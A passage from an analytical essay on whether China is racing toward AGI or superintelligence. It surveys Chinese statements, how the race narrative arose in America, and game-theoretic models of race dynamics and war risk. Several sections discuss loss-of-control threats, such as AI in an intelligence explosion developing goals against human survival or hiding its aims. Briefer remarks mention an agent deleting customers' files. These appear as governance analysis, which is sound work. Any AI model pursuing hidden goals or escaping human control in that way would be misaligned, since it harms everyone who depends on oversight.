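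Few of these uses require the world's best general-purpose model. A drone that has to recognise a tank needs a small model that runs on board. Hacking is the main exception, because frontier models are much better at it than older ones. Military demand therefore gives Beijing a reason to want good AI and to fear American AI, but little reason to gamble on superintelligence unless Chinese leaders come to believe it would decide a war.

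### Superintelligence

The best evidence that anyone in China is racing for superintelligence comes from the companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that superintelligence was the "ultimate goal" (Jamestown Foundation, 2025). Company leaders also talk openly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now believe in AGI but mostly not in superintelligence, though Wu is at least one exception.

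In the American version of self-improvement, AI works mainly on software. It writes code and runs experiments that lead to a better model, which then does the same work faster. Many Chinese scientists expect self-improvement to take longer and to require AI to learn from the physical world. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes building a "brain" that understands language and images, then giving it hands and feet. The system predicts what will happen, acts, observes the result and corrects itself. This loop is slower than the American one because robots have to move real objects, but China has many factories where they could practise. Qian suspects that the theory is popular partly because China has plenty of factories but is short of chips.

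Chinese companies and laboratories are also automating software work without calling it a path to AGI. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said in 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Its researchers described the work in terms of AI Plus adoption targets, while researchers in California would probably have called it self-improvement. Counting mentions of AGI in Chinese documents would miss such projects.

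Readers also disagree about the government's own words. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, officials call for exploring paths to 通用人工智能, which can mean either "general-purpose AI" or AGI. Transformer considers the wording cautious and uncommitted. Qian notices that the plan treats large general-purpose models separately, so the term must now mean something more ambitious, probably AGI. But AGI doesn't appear in the plan's summary, and Qian's overall judgement is that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". (People in the industry call someone AGI-pilled if they are convinced that AGI is coming soon and will change everything.)

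It helps to ask what a state-led sprint would look like and compare that with what is happening.

| Sign of a state-led sprint | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A target date for AGI | None in AI Plus or the Five-Year Plan |
| Pooled chips | No; rival companies and local governments hold them |
| Heavy buying of foreign chips | Mixed; smugglers bring in many, but officials limit legal imports |
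| Secrecy | Growing; officials restrict some researchers' travel, but companies still publish weights |
| Spending on the American scale | No, though DeepSeek raised about $16 billion in one round |

The lack of a central pool of chips is probably the most informative of these. According to Transformer, a serious state-led AGI project would need centralised compute, and China has less reason than the United States to leave its chips scattered, because it has fewer. The industry ministry wants a national platform for assigning computing work, which could make pooling easier later, but the stated purpose is to fill idle data centres.

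Low spending is weaker evidence that Chinese companies aren't racing. Transformer contrasts the $2 billion or so that Zhipu had raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI, and DeepSeek has since raised more than that in a single round. Chinese companies also can't buy as many chips as they want, so their spending partly depends on how many are available. If they could get ten times as many good chips and still didn't train much larger models, that would be much stronger evidence.

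### Four readings of the same evidence

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and no public statements or behaviour that suggest China is trying to get there before the United States. They apply the same test to the United States and find that it hasn't raced consistently either, since it keeps loosening its chip controls. China's draft export controls of October 2026 slightly weaken the point about technology controls, but most of it still holds because the draft exempts open-source releases.

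Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks China is in several races at once. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to both industry constraints and government policy. Chan, as quoted by Transformer, lists the other races as "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration". Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, compares the American effort to a sprint and the Chinese one to a marathon. This reading fits the evidence well but offers limited reassurance, because a company that learns to do more with fewer chips for commercial reasons will also get closer to the frontier.

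Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group that follows Chinese policy, rejects the idea that the Party is indifferent to AGI. It says the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. The Wire China, a business magazine, says Beijing's interest in deploying AI doesn't mean China isn't AGI-pilled. Both are right that a government can want both deployment and AGI. But Beijing would divide the work in much the same way if it only wanted better factories, so the division Jamestown describes doesn't show which goal comes first.

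The most hawkish position is that China seeks dominance and the United States must beat it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Supporters of this position can cite Chinese sources. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a government research academy, wrote in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, in May 2026 that Xi considers faster AI development a strategic question for China. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey in the same journal, says that China has entered the "first tier" and is at a critical window. This language is competitive, but the survey describes AI as an engine of industrial change, and a country can seek to lead in industry without seeking to disarm anyone.

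The better hawkish argument is about the future. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the Party would start taking AGI seriously. If he is right, its current lack of interest is no reason to relax, because an American government that waited for proof of a change might have little time left to respond. The worry is reasonable, since the Chinese government's thinking is visibly changing. But a crash programme is not necessarily the best precaution, because it is one of the things most likely to make the Party take AGI seriously.

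### The American origins of the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, thinks American actors created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Transformer uses his work with several colleagues to show how companies have used this story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in public money to match it. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a privacy scandal at Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.

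As the stakes grew, people used competition with China to argue for more things. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, said it would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 OpenAI sent the government its suggestions for a national AI plan. It mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules for training data. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Total American spending is far larger than China's, so his claim could only have been true of some narrower category.

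Companies also use the rivalry to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants strict chip controls so that China can't catch up, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, would rather have Chinese models run on American chips than push China to make its own. Each company's idea of how to beat China suits its own business, which is a reason to be somewhat sceptical of both.

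This criticism has limits. A company can profit from a true claim, and Transformer accepts that some people who tell the story sincerely believe it. Not all of the story's promoters sell AI, either. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of the research centres that helped shape American chip policy. It is also Transformer's main funder. The criticism is a reason to ask for evidence about China itself, and the evidence for a state-led sprint to superintelligence is thin.

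### What Chinese officials fear

Chen's article of 13 September 2026, in the internet regulator's journal, shows that the security services worry most about the threat to "political security", which he put first. Hostile forces, he wrote, can use AI to fabricate rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in large quantities. A convincing fake video of Xi, for example, could spread in minutes. Martin lists the other five risks as cyberattacks; espionage and data leaks; American technology controls and alleged monopolies; algorithmic decisions in "social governance"; and AI in war. Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a leap in hacking ability, but didn't accuse anyone of using either against China.

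AI that escapes human control isn't on that list. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) suggests that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that Beijing that month dismissed American warnings about extinction as fearmongering and rejected calls to slow down. According to Rapley, the Chinese authorities reply that Americans who are worried about their own systems are welcome to slow them down.

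Other parts of the state do take loss of control seriously. The day after Chen's article, the internet regulator published a new version of its AI governance framework, non-binding guidance that treats loss of control as a core risk. In January People's Daily (2026) had published an interview with Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who warned against an AI "arms race". He doubted that training on human feedback would keep a superintelligence in line with human wishes, and said it would be better to slow down slightly and get safety right. In July a Qiushi commentary under the pen name Wen Ping argued that technology must always remain a human tool.

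Qiushi went much further in an article on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement so fast that AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a short time. jacquesthibs reports that some Chinese readers take the phrase, 智能爆发, more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence. Whatever the best translation, the mention of human survival makes the alarming reading more natural.

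People disagree about whether the article signals policy. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie researcher, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, and officials read Party journals to learn which ideas are acceptable. But some may take the article as the journal's own view, and it doesn't call for slowing down. For now, it seems right not to treat it as a sign of new policy. A change in policy should show up in binding documents, such as a rule requiring companies to test for self-improvement before they train a larger model. The article does make it harder to claim that the Party has never considered existential risk.

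Persuading China to take superintelligence seriously could also lead it to race, because a government that believes in an intelligence explosion has reason to fear both causing one and being second. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst whom Qian quotes, was relieved in 2025 that China didn't seem AGI-pilled. He worried that a country that came to the idea late would have to pay more to catch up, with dangerous results. If China becomes more concerned about losing control of AI, it could therefore become more open to an agreement or start a sprint, depending partly on what Washington is doing at the time.

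### How a mistaken belief can start a race

Two governments can end up racing even if neither wants to. Suppose each would most like both to hold back, then to race alone, then for both to race, and would least like to be left behind. The invented numbers below give the value of each outcome to the United States, and China's are the mirror image.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
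| United States holds back | 10 | 0 |
| United States races | 7 | 4 |

Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China racing. For the United States, holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 7(1 − *p*) + 4*p*. Racing is better once *p* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Suppose the evidence supports 30%, but companies seeking contracts persuade Washington that it is 50%. The United States starts to race. China sees this and becomes nearly 100% sure that the United States is racing, so it races too, which makes Washington's belief true. Both countries get 4, when they could each have had 10 if both had held back.

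This is the security dilemma in its simplest form. The example depends on each side valuing joint restraint (10) above racing alone (7). If a government valued racing alone at 12 instead of 7, it would race whatever it believed about its rival, and better information wouldn't help. People who think superintelligence would bring lasting dominance tend to set this value high, but people who expect to lose control of superintelligence should set it very low, because nobody would gain from winning.

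Some of the feedback is already visible. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when Washington published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the statement that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), from the Chinese news site Guancha, presents nearly a decade of American measures, from restrictions on Huawei to reports of a possible ban on Chinese models, as one campaign to contain China. American officials would describe many of these measures as defensive.

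Rendall and colleagues conclude that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the story of a race takes hold. Some Chinese scholars are trying to prevent that. Xiao, of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beyond the AI race* that technological rivalry shouldn't be the only thing that defines the next stage of AI. But official Chinese publications also contain language about seizing the "commanding heights" of AI, and an American who reads only those will become more confident that a race is on.

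### How a race between states can lead to war

A race between companies and a race between states could both end in loss of control, and the formal models of that danger work much the same way for both. A race between states adds the danger of war. A company that loses may go bankrupt, but a state that expects to lose has an army, and no court above it can settle the dispute. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways such a war could start.

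The oldest is fear of being overtaken. States that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage have sometimes attacked while they still could. AI could quickly create this fear if one country seemed to be having an intelligence explosion. Some analysts think very advanced AI could find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would take away the rival's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence designed them. But a frightened government might act before it knew whether he was right.

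AI also makes it harder to judge who is stronger. Satellites can count missile silos, but a model's abilities can't be seen from outside, and even its developers often misjudge them. Wars can start because both sides expect to win, and this is more likely when each knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't. For example, a government that has hacked its rival's command systems might not be able to reveal this to convince its rival that it is stronger, because the rival would then repair them. The rival therefore enters the crisis overconfident.

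Automated decisions could turn a crisis into a war that nobody intended. If one country's AI can plan and strike in minutes, its rival has a reason to let machines respond just as fast. Rendall and colleagues see a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand", a system for partly automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and think such systems might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and after the November 2026 summit the US treasury secretary reported a similar understanding with China on military decisions. Although a machine doesn't panic and might calculate more carefully than a tired general, current models can be tricked by an adversary, and people under time pressure tend to trust the machine.

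Beijing claims Taiwan, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. The more each side believes that chips will decide the balance of power, the more dangerous an ordinary crisis over the island becomes.

There are good reasons to doubt that any of this would lead to a deliberate attack. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over what looks like computer research. Spies might also steal enough to keep any lead short. But the first reason is weakening. Rendall and colleagues point out that complacency about superintelligence makes preventive war less likely, and the Qiushi article suggests that Chinese complacency may be ending. The other two reasons aren't conclusive either, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in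 Cuba in 1962.

### The proposal to deter a race through sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, proposed using this fear to prevent a race. Three Americans wrote it: Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang. They described "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. If any state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert interference and cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and bomb data centres as a last resort. Since every state would expect this, none would try. The three also opposed an American Manhattan Project for AGI because they expected China to respond. They feared that officials in a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind,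 which they compared to "global Russian roulette".

Deterrence of this kind only works if a state can see the forbidden project, can damage it and would dare to, and each of these is doubtful. A training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other until late on, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Bombing one data centre wouldn't destroy copies of the model elsewhere, and it is unclear whether cyberattacks would do enough damage. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start the war the threat was meant to prevent. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued within weeks that mutual sabotage probably won't work. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the plan needed changes before it could meet the conditions for deterrence.

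Timing may be the hardest problem with sabotaging a rival's AI project. A state that sabotages early is attacking ordinary research, perhaps on a false alarm. If it waits until the danger is obvious, its rival's AI may already be good enough to defend itself. China would probably have more reason than the United States to strike first, because it has far fewer chips and couldn't match an American sprint. The threat of sabotage also gives both countries a reason to hide their most advanced projects, which makes it harder for either to tell whether the other is racing.

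## How a race changes the risk of catastrophe

A race can end in disaster without a war if the competitors cut back on safety to get ahead. Economists and philosophers have built several mathematical models of this. Most are about companies, though some of the modelers think they may also apply to the United States and China. The models don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, because the modelers choose the numbers. They are more useful for showing which assumptions imply that no competitor can risk slowing down.

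### Why the leader cuts corners

Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013, published in *AI & Society* in 2016). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

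A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *D*. The leader wants to be as careful as it can without losing. If it chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth that much. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up therefore holds back as long as

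*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

So the leader chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula with a longer explanation.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. With the same lead and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk is 80%. If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader can take every precaution and the risk is zero. These numbers illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Nobody knows how to measure enmity between Washington and Beijing on this scale, or how to convert a lag of several months into a value of *D*.

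Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for μ = 2:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
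| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that doesn't know a rival is close has less reason to take risks. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42% if all capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own.

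More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many competitors.

### Whether holding back makes a state safer

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Two states decide when to launch artificial general intelligence. It is worth *V* to the winner, costs *I* to launch and turns out safe with probability π. If it isn't safe, both states suffer a loss *R*. Assuming that the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

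- for the state that launches: π*V* − (1 − π)*R* − *I*
- for the state that lets its rival launch: −(1 − π)*R*.

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. A state would rather launch than follow whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, costs 1 to launch, and would make each state lose 10 if it went wrong. A state does better by launching than by following once the prize is worth more than 2, but it expects a net gain from launching only if the prize is worth more than 12. Between 2 and 12, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each state launches even though it expects a net loss. If each state would lose 100 instead of 10, the region runs from 2 to 102.

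Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. Holding back protects nobody in Tan's AI race, but a state that doesn't strike first in a nuclear standoff survives, so fear can deter it from attacking. Waiting is then worth 0 rather than an expected loss of 5. With the same numbers, a first strike would make sense only for a prize worth more than 12, and that figure rises as the weapons become more destructive.

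The outcome is worse if each state trusts its own precautions more than its rival's. Suppose the American government believes that its own AI would be safe half the time and China's only 40% of the time. Its expected loss from letting China go first rises from 5 to 6, and the smallest prize that would justify launching falls from 2 to 0. Tan calls this extra motive to launch the "saviour premium". The premium grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI may also rush the most to build it.

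This assumes that the rival will launch if a state holds back. If both states held back, each would get 0, which is better than either payoff in the suicide region. Tan's result therefore explains why a state finds it hard to leave a race already under way, but it doesn't show that the states had to start one. Tan accepts that a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found stable cooperation in a game that begins before the race does.

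Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, because in their model a state can make its own victory safer by pausing. Each of two states either pauses or races to superintelligence. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its AI is safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers.

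A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe costs *C*. *W* is the winner's advantage, so *W* = 1 means that the loser gets nothing. The last quantity, σ, measures how uncertain the outcome is. With a low σ, even a small advantage nearly settles the race. For two equally capable states, the formulas in their appendix give these results:

| | Both race if *C* is below | Both pause if *C* is above |
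|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (*W* = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller prize, low uncertainty (*W* = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two limits, each state wants to do whatever the other does. Both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but neither wants to pause alone, so the outcome depends on whether each trusts the other to pause. Above the upper limit, a state pauses even if its rival races.

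The outcome is different when one state is ahead. Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, the leader's advantage is 0.2 (slightly more than the boost a state gets from racing) and the loss from a catastrophe is 2. The leader then pauses even if the laggard races, and the laggard races rather than join the pause. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion". It closely resembles what Americans fear when they say that China won't slow down. The laggard would join the pause only if it thought the loss from a catastrophe would be more than 3.6.

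Much therefore depends on how bad governments think a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues believe governments are coming to see it as worse. They cite open letters from researchers, American opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. These are weak evidence of what the leaders who would have to decide think. Two of the paper's authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium.

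### Whether each side can see the other slow down

States and companies can watch each other and change course during a race. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a steady speed *g*, less than 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster can happen at any time and would end both companies' profits.

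A company's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a lower rate, β. Let λ be the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate. The results depend on where λ falls:

- If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the companies race, and they can't sustain a safe pace.
- If λ is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and keeping pace with safety research are equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by changing its behaviour alone.
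- If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, keeping pace is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.

Racing is faster than the safe pace by 1 − *g*. If both companies race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), so both prefer to race when the danger is smaller than this gain. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α. If the danger is greater than this loss, slowing down is worthwhile even if the rival never does. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two limits are 0.5 and 1.

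Secrecy makes restraint harder because a company that breaks its restraint can build up a lead before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh also consider this case, letting companies hide a new model for a fixed time before releasing it. In the middle range of danger, companies keep to the safe pace only if the hiding time is short enough. With the constants above, the discount rate of 3 from their illustrations and a constant danger beyond the safety line, companies can keep to the safe pace with a hiding time about seven times as long when the danger is 0.9 as when it is 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the hiding time.

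The same two economists examined trust in an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which assumes that a company that stops can't start again. If each company sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because the one that stops knows its rival will follow. Both may race until disaster if they learn of a stop too slowly, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be the kind that never stops. Faster detection can even do harm when trust is moderate, because each company is then tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

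*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. In its main example, the follower is six months behind, and 81% of its initial progress comes from knowledge spreading from the leader. If the leader stopped, that source would gradually run out, so the follower would need 12 months to catch up. If both countries paused, their stocks of chips would keep growing, so a country that secretly restarted could advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. After two years the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up, which would leave the leader less time to notice and respond.

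In this example, the countries can sustain the pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules out a pause from the start. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when a pause is possible, so better monitoring allows restraint but does not guarantee it.

Some of these models predict racing and others predict restraint mainly because they make different assumptions about what happens when one side holds back. In Tan's model, the rival launches anyway and the danger is the same. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state can remove the danger from its own possible victory, but doing so makes that victory less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the rival can see the restraint and respond by holding back too. Greater danger therefore has no effect in Tan's model but can stop the race in the others. People who say that superintelligence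 is too dangerous to race for are assuming that their own side's restraint would reduce the danger or lead the rival to hold back.

### How much of the speed comes from competition

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the reasons AI companies hurry. The paper models three companies that take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to use for capability research. Reaching that final stage early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three have.

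| | Compute spent on capability research | Time taken | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer affects who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

When the companies are racing, a month's delay by all of them would lower the risk from 75% to about 73%, which in Gan's units cuts the total hazard by 8.3 points. A month's delay by one company brings only a third of that benefit, about 2.8 points. That company loses 0.25 points because its reward comes later and 2.5 points because its rivals become more likely to win. These losses equal the benefit, so no company slows down. Under a common rule, all the companies slow by the same amount and none falls behind, so each loses only the 0.25 points for a month's delay.

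The contest for the prize is therefore the main reason the companies keep racing in this example. But Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the importance of arriving early so that companies would race at that speed. The example therefore shows only how a race compares with other arrangements, because the race itself is assumed. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains less of the difference.

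Restraint by one company doesn't reduce the risk much. If only one of the three adopts the slow pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

Requiring more safety work also reduces the risk less than one might expect, because companies respond by racing harder. If every company has to devote 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the risk falls only to 54%. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race because it covers audits and controls but not speed.

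The risk also rises with the number of companies, from 53% with two to 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a similar result from a different set-up, in which companies divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are split among more companies, more go to speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, beyond a certain number, companies race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off.

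These results suggest that China adds to the danger mainly by making a common rule harder to reach. If a Chinese company is a fourth competitor of the same kind, it raises the risk in Gan's example by only 6 percentage points, because the three American companies were already racing. The difference in risk between a race and a common rule is 69 points, and Washington could impose a rule on American companies but not on Chinese ones. The comparison is rough because Gan didn't design the model for a state-backed foreign company.

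### What a state-led rival changes

A government that steers its AI companies would affect at least four quantities in these models, and some of these effects would raise the risk while others would lower it.

Enmity would probably rise, because a defeat would threaten a country's security and not just a company's profits. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.3 to 0.9 increases the risk of disaster from 33% to 78%. A country can see a rival's AI company as a threat to its security even if the rival's government doesn't own the company. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) reports that Chinese military researchers consistently connected the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program played Go at a superhuman level, with those of the United States. The US Defense Department has since strengthened that impression by awarding Anthropic, Google,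 OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million.

Secrecy would probably rise as well. Governments can classify research and restrict what scientists say, as Chinese officials have begun to do. Secrecy lowers the risk in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, which concerns what teams know about each other's capability when each makes a single choice. It raises the risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which concerns whether a rival can detect a change of speed in time to respond. Fudenberg and Koh's model seems more relevant here, because the United States and China already know a good deal about each other's released AI models but can't see the work inside each other's companies. Hiding that work makes restraint harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues also recognise that secrecy can damage trust.

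China's open-weight models tend to reduce the pressure to race. In Gan's model of competing companies, the race slows to the pace of the common rule if every company publishes all its findings at once, because no company can then get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep some research to themselves, which weakens the effect. The model also doesn't account for published findings reaching foreign competitors.

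A second country adds competitors, but its government could reduce their number by merging them, which Armstrong and colleagues consider one of the more helpful things anyone could do. China hasn't done this and still has dozens of developers. A merger would also combine the companies' chips and probably shrink the American lead, which raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If two Chinese companies that were each 0.2 behind merged into one that was 0.1 behind, the risk at an enmity of 0.5 would rise from 60% to 80%.

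A state-led race would make it easier to commit to restraint at home, because a government that can give orders to all its companies can turn the weak restraint of one company into something more like Gan's common rule. Its promises to foreigners wouldn't become more believable, since a government that can order a halt can also order a secret restart. Higher enmity and secrecy make a state-led race more dangerous, while control over domestic companies makes a slowdown more achievable if the government wants one. We can't tell from the models which effect is larger, because that depends on how the government uses its control.

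### Objections to the models

One objection is that safety and speed aren't always opposed. In the online discussion *AI Arms Race*, a commenter replied to the model by Armstrong and colleagues that developers would need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world. For example, researchers worried about safety helped develop training from human feedback, which made chatbots useful. Companies also have trouble selling an agent that deletes customers' files.

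We can add this to the model by assuming that the first half of all precautions doesn't slow a team down, so no team has a reason to go below a safety level of 0.5. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can then choose 0.7, and the risk falls from 80% to 30%. But the remaining precautions, such as delaying a release to check whether an AI system has hidden aims, take time, and they may matter most for preventing a loss of control.

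Another objection is that people too readily describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes that description and has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom. The objection is right for a wide range of assumptions. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing is always the better choice for equally matched states only if the harm from a catastrophe is below the lower limit. Someone who believes that superintelligence could kill everyone would presumably put the harm well above 1.6 times the value of winning.

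Tan's strongest results depend on the assumption that the winner takes everything, which is also doubtful. In the earlier example, if the loser kept a quarter of the prize, the lowest prize worth launching for would double from 2 to 4. If the two states shared the prize equally, neither would have a reason to go first. Specialists who doubt that a lead of a few months would be decisive should therefore expect a milder race. But a government that wrongly believes the winner takes everything will race as hard as if it were true.

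The models also treat each country as one person with one goal. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of American presidents who have to win elections every four years. In China, a company might race while the government doesn't, and Washington could easily mistake the company's effort for the government's.

Finally, the players in most of these models know how dangerous the technology is. Real developers disagree widely about that, and a company or government that underestimates the danger will race in situations where these models predict restraint, which makes the hopeful results less reassuring than they look.

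### What experts expect from competition

A survey can show how seriously people in the field take the problem, though it can't replace these models. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from many countries to rate 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers.

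The experts gave competitive dynamics a severity rating of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities as the highest on the list. They estimated a 16.6% chance (95% interval: 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies carried on as before, compared with 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

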